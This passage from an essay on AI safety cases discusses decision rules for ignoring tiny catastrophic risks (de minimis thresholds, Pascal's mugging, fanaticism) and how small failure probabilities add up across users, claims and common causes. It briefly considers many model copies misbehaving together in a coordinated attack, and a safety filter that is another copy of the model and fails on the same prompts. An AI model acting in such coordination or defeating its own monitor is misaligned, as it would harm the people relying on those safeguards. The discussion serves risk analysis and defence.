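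$$\frac{10\times\left(\frac14\right)^9\times\frac34}{\left(\frac14\right)^{10}}=30.$$

For exactly eight conditions, the figure is 405. The operator should therefore expect many warnings before the accident. Warnings can also show that the estimate is wrong. If the estimate is right, the operator should see about 0.3 days with exactly nine conditions in 10,000 days. The probability of seeing three is then about three in 1,000, so if the operator does see three, it is much more plausible that the conditions are more common than assumed or share a cause.

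A manager can take a little reassurance from the same three days, because each day without an accident is weak evidence that accidents are rare, and an operator can count it towards a bound. But those days do not help to show that an accident is far-fetched, since only the tenth condition was missing. The incident at Davis-Besse, 18 months before Three Mile Island, ended safely because the operators found the stuck valve in time. By the close-shave principle, that incident was enough to show that a stuck valve which misled the operators was not a far-fetched start to a serious accident.

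## May a decision-maker ignore a tiny chance of an enormous loss?

Suppose that an AI system has a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is

$$8\times10^9\times10^{-6}=8{,}000.$$

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, calls the expected death toll "an awful lot of corpses to build a single technical product on". Yet the system will almost certainly kill nobody, and people ignore one-in-a-million chances every day. A developer who has shown that the probability of a catastrophe is at most one in a million, but cannot exclude it as far-fetched, still has to decide how much weight to give it.

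Under expected utility theory, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes as the prevailing theory of rational decision, a decision-maker does the same sum as for expected loss, but with a number for how good or bad each outcome is (its utility), and chooses the act with the highest total. Smith (2024) observes in *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk* that no step in this procedure allows an outcome to be ignored because it is unlikely. But when he is missing an ingredient and wonders whether to drive to the shops, he does not seriously consider that he might kill somebody on the way. He thinks it can be rational to leave out such outcomes, even when doing so saves no effort.

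### Big bang, low bar

Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, defends a principle that he thinks applies to every hazardous activity: the more disastrous a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Expected loss gives one exact version of this. If a decision-maker is willing to disregard an expected loss of up to $E$ deaths, a failure that would kill $L$ people must have a probability below

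$$p=\frac{E}{L}.$$

If $E$ is a thousandth of a death, a failure that would kill 1,000 people has to be rarer than one in a million, and one that would kill everybody has to be rarer than one in eight trillion. Price gives no formula himself and doesn't say how fast the threshold should fall.

Some institutions already follow Price's principle. He quotes the philosopher Heather Douglas on emergency rooms, which accept many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, and on criminal courts, which let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. In both, a decision that risks the worse mistake requires stronger evidence. Price criticizes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* for treating talk of AI wiping out humanity as fearmongering. He argues that the editors could not have been certain enough to dismiss the concern.

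One reply is that nobody can measure the probability of an AI catastrophe. Price thinks AI differs from other risks only in degree here, since nobody had large trials to draw on before the Space Shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 either. NASA's managers said they aimed for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put the risk at about one in 100. Decision-makers often have only rough, disputed figures like these.

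Price derives a tolerable level of risk from commercial aviation, which has about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, or roughly one accident in ten million flights. He suggests this rate as a very crude upper bound on the tolerable risk from AI that threatens the species. But it is unclear what in AI corresponds to a flight. The bound would be hopelessly lax if it applied to each conversation, and very strict if it applied to a whole century.

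### Letting the stakes decide

A decision-maker who lets a large enough loss outweigh any improbability is easy to exploit. In Smith's example, a stranger demands your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will order a nuclear strike and start a war that kills billions. You don't believe him, but you can't rule it out. If the chance that he is telling the truth is one in a billion, refusing leads to several expected deaths, so to maximize expected value you must hand over the wallet. Even if you lower the chance to one in a hundred billion, you may still have to hand it over, because the loss can grow too once you count the animals, the suffering of the survivors and the generations who would never be born.

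Philosophers call this problem "Pascal's mugging" and the underlying attitude "fanaticism". *In Defence of Moderation* (Jacob Barrett, 2024) defines a theory as fanatical if it always prefers a chance of enough value to a sure but finite amount, however small the chance. The same holds for losses. A fanatical regulator could be unable to approve anything, because a critic could keep describing worse catastrophes until one outweighed the benefits.

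Price accepts that the objection is reasonable. He replies that we have to rely on the expertise of the people raising the concern, and that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are in any case "very far from tiny". This answers someone who wants to dismiss the whole subject, but it is less helpful to people writing a safety case, who are trying to get the probability down to exactly the range where the mugging problem starts.

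Still, his principle does not have to lead to fanaticism. The threshold could keep falling as losses grow but never drop below some floor, say one in a quadrillion. The rival rules differ on whether there should be a floor and whether it should be a probability.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

The most direct rule is a de minimis threshold, a probability below which a decision-maker treats a risk as zero. *Expected value theory is fanatical, but that's a good thing* traces the idea back at least to d'Alembert in 1761 and Buffon in 1777. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) defends a modern version that applies however large the stakes.

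His best argument is that people who always maximise expected utility can needlessly end up, with high probability, "poor and on death's door". He draws this lesson partly from the St Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails, and wins £2 if that happens on the first toss, £4 on the second, £8 on the third, and so on. The expected winnings are

$$\sum_{n=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{2^n}\times 2^n=1+1+1+\dots=\infty.$$

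Somebody who cared only about expected winnings would therefore pay everything they had for one game, and would almost certainly lose most of it. Ignoring outcomes whose probability is below some threshold makes the expected winnings finite. Thorstad (2025) reports in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)* that Monton's threshold is $5\times10^{-16}$, or one in two quadrillion. Only the first 50 outcomes are more likely than that, so the game is worth about £50.

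Thorstad also gives two older proposals, Condorcet's of about one in 100,000 and Borel's of one in a million. Condorcet's threshold is 20 billion times as high as Monton's, and it is hard to see how anyone could justify a particular figure in between. High thresholds conflict with ordinary prudence. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, whom Thorstad quotes, point out that cycling 35 miles carries a one-in-a-million risk of death. Condorcet's threshold would let a cyclist ignore that risk, but as they also point out, nobody calls it fanatical to wear a helmet.

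A lower threshold avoids the helmet problem but still has a structural one. Kaczmarek's *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger* reports Yoaav Isaacs's objection that people who ignore small probabilities will pass up long shots worth taking and accept arbitrarily large risks for almost no reward. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, adds that they become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, and between a bad outcome and a far worse one at the same odds. A developer whose model's risk had just fallen below the threshold would have no reason to spend any money on making the model ten times safer, or on ensuring that an accident killed thousands of people instead of everyone.

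The rule can also make a person lose money for certain. Suppose a trader ignores probabilities below one in a million and is offered a contract that depends on a coin toss. On tails, the contract lapses. On heads, it pays £100 but carries a 1.5-in-a-million chance of a £1 billion loss. Before the toss, the chance of the loss is only 0.75 in a million, so she ignores it, values the contract at £50 and buys it for £10. If the coin lands heads, the chance doubles and she has to count it. The expected loss is now £1,500, so she pays another £10 to get out. She ends up £20 poorer on heads and £10 poorer on tails. She could foresee this and decline the contract, but then she would be refusing to pay £10 for something that is worth £50 under her own rule.

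In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) reject any rule that lets people ignore risks below a probability threshold. They argue that such a rule either requires people to ignore things they should not, including a person's certain death, or is impossible to apply with ordinary limits of time and information. The first problem arises especially when a large risk can be split into many small ones.

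### Ignoring what is outlandish

Kaczmarek uses two cases to argue that a cutoff for ignoring outcomes should not be based on probability. In "Mugger", a shifty man promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension if you give him your pocket change. In "Moonshot", a warlord is withholding medicine from millions of children and will release it if you give him your pocket change and it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that both offers have the same expected value. He would refuse the first and accept the second, and he thinks many people would do the same.

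Expected utility theory treats the two offers alike. A probability threshold that excludes the spell may well exclude snow in Los Angeles too. Kaczmarek distinguishes them on the grounds that the snow is only rare, whereas the spell "stretches reality into fantasy".

His first attempt at a rule lets people ignore outcomes that are far enough from their best understanding of the world. When they are unsure which theory of the world is right, they average the distance across the theories. But averaging can let them ignore a likely disaster. Suppose you think two theories of physics are equally likely, and a device in your garage will destroy the world if the first is true and do nothing if the second is. The disaster is close on one theory and far-fetched on the other, so its average distance is about halfway between. That might be far enough to ignore, even though the chance of destroying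 the world is 50%. In another example, averaging would allow someone to bet everything on an outcome with a 2% probability, because the two more likely outcomes are both too distant on average.

So he revises the rule. An outcome is outlandish only if it happens solely in models of the world that you scarcely believe, and if those models together get only a tiny share of your belief. Cold snaps fit everyday meteorology, so the snow can't be ignored. Neither can the garage device, because you half believe the theory on which it works. The spell can be ignored, so you may treat paying the mugger as simply losing pocket change, though you may also pay him in case the spell works.

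This prevents the mugger from succeeding just by promising more. His first promise may sound mundane, but if he keeps raising it, he eventually has to claim something that no individual could do. However, this approach again relies on probability, because somebody has to decide how small a "tiny share" is. The objections to thresholds then apply to theories of the world instead of to events. With a new technology, people may also disagree about which models deserve belief.

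Smith's rule uses abnormality instead, in the sense of how much special explanation an outcome would need given the evidence. As he sets it out in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, the decision-maker strikes out every state of the world whose abnormality is above a threshold and calculates as usual with the rest. If $\Delta$ says that none of the abnormal states obtains, the value of an act $A$ is

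$$\sum_S P(S\mid\Delta)\,u(A,S),$$

where $u(A,S)$ is the utility of doing $A$ in state $S$. Smith lets people use either this figure or ordinary expected utility, so abnormal risks are ones they may ignore, not ones they must.

Smith's motivating case, taken from Balfour (2021), is a choice between two grocery shops. The road to one runs closer to some diplomatic buildings, so a driver who takes it is slightly more likely to hit an envoy's car, wreck urgent peace talks and so start a global nuclear war. If the driver counts this risk, it may outweigh the distances and prices that the decision ought to depend on. Smith concludes that it is sometimes right to ignore even the worst outcome imaginable.

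Lundgren and Stefánsson disagree, and say that nobody should ever ignore the most extreme risks. They also have a more technical objection. Suppose two acts do equally well in every normal state, but one does worse in an abnormal state. If you ignore the abnormal state, the acts tie, so the rule allows you to choose the worse one. Smith answers that ordinary expected utility can break ties. This works for safety improvements that are free, but one that costs even a penny does slightly worse in the normal states, so there is no tie to break.

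Lundgren and Stefánsson's example of radon, a radioactive gas, is more useful for safety cases. Building materials release radon, usually in minute quantities, and Lundgren and Stefánsson think Smith's rule would let a builder ignore the possibility of a dangerous amount because such an amount would be abnormal. Smith replies that a low average does not make a high reading abnormal. If someone had thoroughly tested the batch of materials being used and cleared it, a high reading would need explaining, and the builder might then be entitled to ignore the possibility. By the same reasoning, a model's low average rate of harmful answers does not entitle its developer to ignore the rare harmful ones.

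Smith is surely right about the groceries, but it is less clear how far the example applies to safety cases. People write those for systems that somebody already has a specific reason to fear, unlike a trip to the shops. Smith and Kaczmarek may disagree even about rare but ordinary events, such as snow in Los Angeles, which Kaczmarek reads Smith as allowing people to ignore.

### Ignoring nothing

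Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, accepts that tiny probabilities of enormous value can control a decision, because he thinks the alternatives are worse. *Tiny probabilities of great value* illustrates his point with a story. You have a year to live, and the devil offers to replace it with a 0.999 probability of ten happy years and immediate death otherwise. You accept. He then offers a hundred years with a probability of $0.999^2$, and you accept again, since each trade makes the prize ten times as long and cuts your chance of getting it by only a thousandth. After 50,000 trades, you have less than one chance in $10^{21}$ of living for $10^{50{,}000}$ years, and you die. If you had stopped after ten trades, you would have had a better than 99% chance of ten billion years.

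Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that there are only three ways to respond to sequences like this. You can take every trade, which is fanatical. You can refuse at some point, which they call timid because it means turning down a vastly better prize to avoid a tiny drop in the probability of winning. Or you can say that each trade is an improvement but the last position is worse than the first, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

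A de minimis threshold is a version of timidity, but it barely helps here. With Monton's threshold, you would make about 35,000 trades and end with a one in two quadrillion chance of survival. With Borel's, you would make nearly 14,000 and end with a one in a million chance. The same puzzle would arise with a doctor and a series of experimental drugs, so dismissing the devil as outlandish doesn't resolve it.

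Wilkinson lists further problems with avoiding fanaticism. People who avoid it must either rank gambles with the same structure inconsistently or let absurdly small differences in probability decide a choice. Their rankings may also depend on remote events that nobody can affect. Suppose somebody avoids fanaticism by putting a ceiling on total value, so that each extra happy life counts for less the more good the world already contains. To choose between two policies today, they might first have to find out how happy the ancient Egyptians were. The ceiling may also fail to prevent fanaticism. *Summary: Against Anti-Fanaticism*, on a paper by Christian Tarsney, explains that if the universe is already very likely to be very good, a theory with a ceiling will prefer changing the probability of extinction to improving every outcome.

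The main objection to counting every risk, however improbable, is still Pascal's mugger, a stranger who threatens enormous harm unless he is paid. A defender of the rule can reply that larger threats are less likely to be real. If the chance that a stranger can affect $N$ lives falls in proportion to $1/N^2$, the expected number of lives at stake falls in proportion to $1/N$, so a larger threat carries less weight. But the defender has to explain why the chance should fall that fast, and a mugger could always claim to be an exception.

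The answer also depends on whose lives count. If only people alive today do, a loss cannot exceed eight billion deaths, and Häggström's example of a risk of one in $10^{30}$ gives almost no expected deaths. He notes that Bostrom's conservative estimate for future people on this planet is $10^{16}$, which would raise the expected deaths from a one-in-a-million risk from 8,000 to 10 billion. Some of Bostrom's larger estimates, which allow for settling other galaxies, give trillions of expected deaths even at one in $10^{30}$, which would make even ordinary acts like crossing the street hard to justify. Häggström gives the figure of 8,000 "very serious weight" but will not call a release wrong because of that calculation alone.

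### One decision under each rule

Suppose a hospital group can adopt an AI system that is certain to save 20 lives but has a one-in-a-hundred-million chance of causing human extinction. The expected loss from the extinction risk is 80 lives, counting only people alive now.

| Rule | What happens to the risk of extinction | May the group go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Condorcet's or Borel's threshold | Below the threshold, so it counts as zero | Yes |
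| Monton's threshold | Above the threshold, so it counts as 80 deaths | No |
| Kaczmarek's rule, if the route to extinction fits ordinary models of the world | Counts as 80 deaths | No |
| Kaczmarek's rule, if the route exists only in models that nobody on the board much believes | The board may ignore it | Yes |
| Ignore nothing | Counts as 80 deaths | No |

A system that saved 100 lives would pass even the strictest rule, unless future people count, since even $10^{16}$ of them would raise the expected cost to 100 million lives. A board that ignores nothing also has to consider tiny chances of enormous benefits, such as the system saving somebody who later prevents a pandemic or a war. If the system were as likely to avert extinction as to cause it, the two chances would cancel, leaving only the benefit to the 20 patients. Nobody knows how to estimate chances that small well enough to say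 which is larger, so the verdict may depend on which remote possibilities the board happened to think of.

The developers' figure of one in a hundred million is itself doubtful. If their argument is as likely to be flawed as the one in Ord and colleagues' example, and a flaw would be as dangerous, the total risk is about 1.01 in a million, just above Borel's threshold. A group that applied the threshold to the developers' figure would approve the system, even though allowing for a flawed argument brings the expected deaths to some 8,000.

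### What the dispute over AI risk is about

In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* (2026), Richard Yetter Chappell says he usually can't tell whether other philosophers who dismiss AI risk think its probability is negligible or think we should ignore it even if it isn't. He finds both positions unreasonable and offers a deliberately minimal argument against them. He argues that humanity will develop artificial superintelligence sooner or later, and that reasonable uncertainty should allow at least a 1% chance of this happening within five years. He adds that we cannot be confident humanity would long survive it, and that we should not neglect credible near-term risks of that kind. He concludes only that the risk deserves urgent research and precautions.

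Chappell's 1% is the chance that superintelligence will be developed, not that it will cause extinction. But even if superintelligence had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, the combined risk would be one in 100,000, or 80,000 expected deaths. One reader replied that the chance of superintelligence in any given decade was far below 1%, because current language models lack abilities that it would need. The reader also thought that safety research already had plenty of money and little prospect of success. These objections dispute Chappell's facts, but the reader did not argue that a 1% chance would be too small to matter.

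Häggström puts the current risk of AI wiping out humanity much higher, "well into the realm of double-digit percentages", and says that developers should have to show convincingly, before deployment, that the risk is small. He borrows Scott Aaronson's term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction at which a person would still let AI development go ahead. Aaronson's own is 2%, or 160 million expected deaths, partly because he hopes that AI will save us from other catastrophes. Häggström doesn't give his own figure but says that it is far below his estimate of the present risk. They therefore differ about how much risk the benefits could justify, but neither proposes to ignore any risk.

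Thorstad was replying to an essay in which Chappell argued that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the expected stakes high, whatever happens in the other 99%. Thorstad calls this kind of reply the "nontrivial probability gambit", in which defenders of a claim respond to the charge that it is implausible and poorly supported by giving it a modest probability without adding any evidence. He thinks anyone can do the same. As a parody, he suggests that everyone in the future might be tied up and made to listen to Christmas carols forever, and says he would happily put the probability below $10^{-100}$. Countless strong claims can be made about the distant future, and most are incompatible with one another, so most must have very low probabilities. He holds that the default probability for a claim without good evidence is trivial.

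His main target is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which some people need in order to argue that preventing extinction now has astronomical value. In its strong versions, the risk of extinction is 10–20% this century, will fall to a ten-thousandth of that or less within a few centuries, and will stay there for a million years or more. If the risk never fell, surviving this century would gain humanity only another five to ten centuries on average. Thorstad says it isn't obvious whether the probability that all these claims are true is near 1%, $10^{-5}$, or $10^{-15}$. He adds that people who make the gambit tend to make it repeatedly. If each of eight claims has a 1% chance given the ones before it, their joint probability is $10^{-16}$, which is below even Monton's threshold.

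Chappell replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He said he had used illustrative numbers to explain how expected value works, because Thorstad had written as if calling the evidence for the hypothesis "inconclusive" were enough to set it aside. He also thinks the carols are far less credible than the time of perils.

So the two disagree mainly about the probability. Dismissing Thorstad's parody requires no special rule, since at $10^{-100}$ even the fate of $10^{50}$ people adds almost nothing to an expected value. A 1% chance of disaster is above every threshold proposed in this debate. Kaczmarek's rule would not remove it either, because that rule applies to models of the world that get a tiny share of belief, and 1% is hardly tiny. The choice of rule matters only at much smaller probabilities, like the one in the hospital example.

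They also disagree about the burden of proof. Thorstad puts it on people who make strong claims about the future, whereas Price and Häggström put it on people who would set a catastrophic risk aside. The two demands concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. A charity that wants money to secure the next million years should have to argue that it can affect them. A company that wants to release a model should have to argue that the release is safe for people alive now, and weaknesses in the charity's argument would not help it do so.

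## When do many small probabilities add up to one that cannot be dismissed?

A failure that happens in one conversation in a billion can still belong in a safety case if the system has enough users. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, according to an OpenAI figure reported by the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each of them had one conversation a week and the failures were independent, the chance of at least one failure in any given week would be about 70%. A developer who applied Borel's threshold of one in a million to each conversation separately would dismiss this failure, even though it would probably happen within a week.

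### From one conversation to a billion

If each of $n$ independent conversations fails with probability $p$, the chance of at least one failure is

$$1-(1-p)^n\approx1-e^{-np}.$$

The quantity $np$ is the expected number of failures. Here it is 1.2 a week, so the chance of at least one failure in a week is $1-e^{-1.2}$, or about 0.70. When $np$ is far below 1, the chance of a failure is almost exactly $np$, so doubling the number of users roughly doubles the risk.

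The risk can therefore grow while the model stays the same. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in late February, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). With that many users, the same failure rate would give a 59% chance of at least one failure each week. With 1.2 billion users, the developer would need a failure rate of about one in 119 billion conversations to bring that chance down to 1%. Showing this at 95% confidence would take about 360 billion test conversations without a failure, equal to nearly six years of use at one conversation per user per week.

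All this assumes independence, which developers can seldom be sure of. Whatever the connections between the failures $A_1,\dots,A_n$, however, the probability that at least one occurs lies between two limits:

$$\max_i P(A_i)\;\le\;P(A_1\text{ or }\dots\text{ or }A_n)\;\le\;\sum_i P(A_i).$$

It cannot be lower than the largest single probability, because at least one failure occurs whenever the likeliest one does. It cannot be higher than the sum, because adding the probabilities counts any overlap between failures more than once. The sum is exactly right when no two failures can happen together, like two tickets both winning a lottery that has one prize. (If the sum is above 1, the upper limit is simply 1.)

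For the ChatGPT example, these limits are one in a billion and 1, which tells the developer nothing. They are much more useful when the sum is small. Suppose a safety case depends on forty independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true is

$$0.999^{40}\approx0.961.$$

Even if the claims aren't independent, the chance that at least one is false is at most $40\times0.1\%=4\%$, so the chance that all are true is at least 96%. It is at most 99.9%. The developers don't need to work out how the claims are related, because the worst case is hardly worse than the independent case.

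If a safety case depends on 40 independent claims, and its writers are 99.9% confident in each, there is about a 4% chance that at least one is false. The writers need to state that 4% in the final document, because readers won't see it if each claim is just marked as established. A false claim need not lead to a catastrophe, since something else may prevent one, but the argument would no longer show that the system is safe. Reducing the total doubt to 1% would require 99.975% confidence in each claim. With 693 independent claims at 99.9%, at least one is more likely than not to be false.

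### Many copies of one model

Every conversation with a given model uses the same weights, so any flaw in them is a common cause of failure. Suppose there is a one-in-1,000 chance that a model has some hidden flaw, that a flawed model fails in one conversation in a million, and that a sound model never fails. Before anyone knows whether the flaw is there, the chance that a particular conversation fails is

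$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}=\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000},$$

the same as before. But the weeks look very different.

| Source of the failures | Chance of any failure in a week | Typical number of failures if there are any |
|---|---|---|
| A separate one-in-a-billion chance in each conversation | 70% | 1 or 2 |
| A hidden flaw in the model | 0.1% | 1,200 |
| A single cause that makes every conversation fail at once | One in a billion | 1.2 billion |

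The expected number of failures is 1.2 a week in every row, because expected numbers add up whether or not the events are independent. A common cause makes it less likely that any failure occurs, but if one does, there will be many.

The worst row depends on the threat model. If a single harmful answer could lead to a catastrophe, separate failures are the main worry, because one will soon happen somewhere. If a catastrophe requires many copies to misbehave together, as in the simultaneous attack Clymer and colleagues consider, separate failures are almost harmless. At an average of 1.2 failures a week, ten or more would occur in the same week only about once in 1.7 million weeks. A developer who assumed independence would conclude that a mass failure was practically impossible, even though a hidden flaw could produce 1,200 failures in a week.

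Common causes also change how the risk grows over time. If failures are independent, the risk recurs every week, and at least one failure over a year is practically certain. A hidden flaw is either there or not, so the chance of ever seeing a failure from it stays at 0.1% for as long as the company uses that model. This is why Littlewood and Strigini's "probability of perfection" is attractive. But each new model may have a new flaw, and after ten releases with the same odds, the chance that at least one had a flaw is about 1%.

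Where several safeguards would all have to fail, a common cause is bad news. The probability that they all fail is at most the smallest of their individual probabilities, and it may be that high. The filter in an earlier example missed one harmful answer in 1,000, and the model produced one in a million, which gives one in a billion if the two are independent. Suppose instead that the filter is another copy of the model, and that a tenth of the prompts that produce a harmful answer also disable the filter. The combined probability is now

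$$10^{-6}\times(0.1+0.9\times0.001)\approx10^{-7},$$

which is a hundred times as high. If every such prompt disabled the filter, the filter would contribute nothing. Developers who know only the two separate failure rates can therefore claim a bound of one in a million and no better.

### Cutting a risk into 10,000 pieces

Suppose that a system has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that the developers ignore anything with a probability below one in 100,000. An analyst divides the catastrophe into 10,000 equally likely, mutually exclusive scenarios, according to who starts it, on which day and by what method. Each scenario has a probability of one in a million, which is below the threshold, so the developers ignore them all and the safety case omits a risk 1,000 times as high as the threshold. This can happen even if the analyst is honest, because a more thorough analysis distinguishes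 more scenarios. Under this rule, the most careful teams would therefore ignore the most risk.

In a smaller example from Smith, you want to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and one in 10,000 houses like yours has asbestos in the walls. Half of these houses have blue asbestos and half have brown, and the two are equally harmful. Suppose you may ignore any outcome with a probability below one in 15,000. You then have to consider asbestos if you list it as one outcome, but you may ignore it if you list the two colours separately, because each has a probability of one in 20,000. Smith, following Chad Lee-Stronach, calls this the disjunction problem.

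Smith shows that always using the most detailed description makes the problem worse. Drilling also releases plaster, wood and concrete, and one could in principle distinguish millions of outcomes by the exact amount and composition of the dust. Each outcome, harmless or not, would then be below the threshold, and ignoring them all would leave nothing to calculate with. Lee-Stronach's alternative is to ignore an outcome only if it is much less likely than some other outcome, but this rules out nothing if the millions of outcomes are about equally likely.

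In *Against the de minimis principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson divide the people at risk instead of the outcomes. They argue that any sensible threshold has to depend on how many people are exposed. A lifetime risk of death of one in a trillion may seem negligible, but in a population of $10^{20}$ it would mean 100 million expected deaths. But then the answer depends on who is deciding. For example, a chemical might have a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of ten million people, spread equally across 1,000 towns. Each town has about a 1% chance of a death, and its council might reasonably call the risk to its residents negligible. The whole country can expect ten deaths, and if the deaths are independent, the chance that nobody dies is about one in 22,000. If all the councils ignore the chemical, the country has in effect ignored an almost certain death, which Lundgren and Stefánsson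 think no rule should allow.

### Does it help to apply the threshold to the total?

Applying the threshold to the total risk rather than to its parts works in the simplest cases. The probability of the catastrophe is still 1% when the analyst divides it into 10,000 stories, and the risks from the two colours of asbestos still add up to one in 10,000.

Lundgren and Stefánsson object that nobody could follow a rule that applies the threshold to the total probability. A regulator assessing a new chemical would have to consider everyone it might affect, including people not yet born, and any other chemicals companies may introduce later. They doubt that even a perfectly rational regulator could do this without seeing the future. Such a rule also loses one of the main attractions of a threshold, which was to save people from analysing small risks, because they would have to analyse those risks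 to know the total.

Aven and Seif, who defend the principle, replied that it is still a "meaningful and useful perspective for handling risk in practice". Stefánsson and Lundgren (2022) continue the exchange in *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* The objection seems weaker for a safety case than for a regulator of chemicals, because a safety case has a stated scope. If it covers one model with certain safeguards for a set period, the developers can add up the probabilities of every outcome on their list and compare the sum with a limit. They don't need to assume the outcomes are independent, because the sum is always an upper bound on the probability that at least one occurs.

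But limiting a safety case's scope leaves out the risk that adds up across safety cases. If ten companies each impose an annual risk of one in 200,000, each meets a threshold of one in 100,000, but together they may impose a risk of one in 20,000. A company could also split its own risk by writing a separate safety case for each product or month. Someone has to set a limit on the total risk and divide it up, as aviation authorities do among a hundred failure conditions. For AI, only a regulator or an agreement among the companies could do this.

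Applying the threshold to the total therefore answers the division objection, but it means developers can no longer drop a story because its own probability is small. They have to keep all 10,000 on the list until they have added up the probabilities, and by then they have bounded the risk instead of ignoring it.

### Abnormality does not add up

Smith's own solution is to ignore what is abnormal instead of what is improbable. If $ab(X)$ measures how much special explanation $X$ would need, then

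$$ab(X\text{ or }Y)=\min\{ab(X),\,ab(Y)\}.$$

To explain how one or the other of two events came about, it is enough to explain the easier one. So if a catastrophe is too normal to ignore, at least one of the scenarios that make it up must be too, however finely an analyst divides it. Even critics Lundgren and Stefánsson grant, in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis* (2023), that this seems to count in favour of abnormality over probability. Under this rule, no ticket's win in a fair lottery is abnormal, since some ticket has to win and the tickets are all alike.

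But the rule that protects against division also prevents small risks from adding up when they should. Smith describes a building damaged in an earthquake, with 20 supports holding up the roof. If any support fails, the roof falls. Engineers have tested each support, and its failure would be both improbable and abnormal. Smith gives no figures, but if each support had an independent 1% chance of failing, the chance of a collapse would be

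$$1-0.99^{20}\approx18\%.$$

By Smith's rule, a collapse is only as abnormal as the failure of the least reliable support. The rule might therefore allow someone deciding whether to live there to ignore the possibility of collapse, which is plainly bad advice.

Smith leaves this problem open. One could set a stricter threshold for this building, but without an independent reason, that looks ad hoc. He also does not think it helps to ignore only outcomes that are both abnormal and improbable, because one could divide the collapse into scenarios so specific that each was improbable. Abnormality alone would then decide which scenarios could be ignored. This objection depends on applying the probability test to each scenario separately. If the test applied to the collapse as a whole, its 18% probability would be too high to ignore.

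Lundgren and Stefánsson make the related objection that an outcome can be abnormal without being rare. They imagine a cancer that needs an abnormal but common condition to develop. The rule could then dismiss the risk of an option that would probably kill somebody. This case involves no aggregation, but as with the roof, the remedy is to check the probability as well.

### Knowing each claim but not all of them

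Philosophers have a version of this problem about knowledge. Suppose a developer has 10,000 independent claims, each with a 99.9% chance of being true. The chance that they are all true is about one in 22,000. It may seem that the developer could know each claim, and people can usually extend their knowledge by deducing something from several things they know. The developer could then apparently come to know that all 10,000 claims are true, even though at least one is almost certainly false.

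One way out is to deny that people can always combine what they know. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio, in *Knowledge and Objective Chance*, devised an argument that this does not answer. They imagine a crowd of people who have each just dropped a marble. Quantum physics gives every marble a minute chance of passing straight through the floor, a process called tunnelling. With enough marbles, at least one will probably do so. Each person believes only that their own marble will land on the floor, and nobody combines the beliefs. The argument goes as follows:

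1. You know something only if there is no close possibility in which you believe it falsely.
2. Suppose that everyone in the crowd knows where their own marble will land. Then in every close possibility, all the marbles land on the floor.
3. If something has a high chance of happening, it happens in at least one close possibility.
4. There is a high chance that at least one marble will tunnel, so in some close possibility one does.
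5. The second and fourth steps contradict each other, so not everyone in the crowd knows.

The people all have the same evidence, so it would be arbitrary to say that some of them know and others don't. It would be just as odd to say that none of them knows, because you would then know where your own marble was going to land if you were alone, but not if enough strangers elsewhere had dropped marbles and formed beliefs about them. The argument works even if the marbles aren't independent, as long as each has a low chance of landing somewhere unexpected and there is a high chance that at least one will.

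Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio call the third step the High Chance–Close Possibility Principle. It is hard to deny, because surely a washing machine with a high chance of breaking down could easily break down. They reject the much stronger claim that everything with *some* chance of happening is a close possibility.

Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider several ways to avoid the problem. Knowledge might require a belief to be true in only *most* close possibilities. Lottery players would then know that they will lose, a result the two philosophers think may be welcome. But people could know two premises and correctly deduce a conclusion without knowing it, because a conclusion that needs both premises can be false in more close possibilities than either premise. The weaker requirement would also count some beliefs that are true by luck as knowledge. Suppose a woman strikes a match, expecting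 it to light as her matches always have. Friction would not have lit this one, but a burst of rare radiation does. Her belief is true in most close possibilities, yet she does not seem to have known that the match would light.

Another response is to judge closeness separately for each person, or even for each belief. My marble then doesn't tunnel in any possibility that is close for my belief, though other people's marbles may. Judging closeness by person still limits how much one person can know at once. Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio consider judging it by belief, which removes that limit, a serious option. However, someone who knows each of many claims may then once again fail to know that they are all true.

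The remaining option is to reject the third step and accept that something very likely to happen may not happen in any close possibility. This fits Williamson's view in "Probability and Danger" that safety from error is "modal, not probabilistic". If each of 10,000 claims is true in every close possibility, then all of them are true together in every close possibility. The combined claim is therefore also safe from error, though its probability may be close to zero. On this view, a person could know that all 10,000 claims are true despite odds of 22,000 to one against it.

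Hawthorne and Lasonen-Aarnio think that giving up the third step threatens the connection between knowledge and danger, which was the original reason for connecting knowledge with close possibilities. If climbing a certain route would probably kill you, it is strange to say you are safe from dying on it. Williamson's answer is consistent, but it is of very little use to developers. It implies that if each of their 10,000 claims is safe from error, the whole set is too. They still have to find out whether each claim is safe, and the low joint probability is a strong reason to think that at least one is false.

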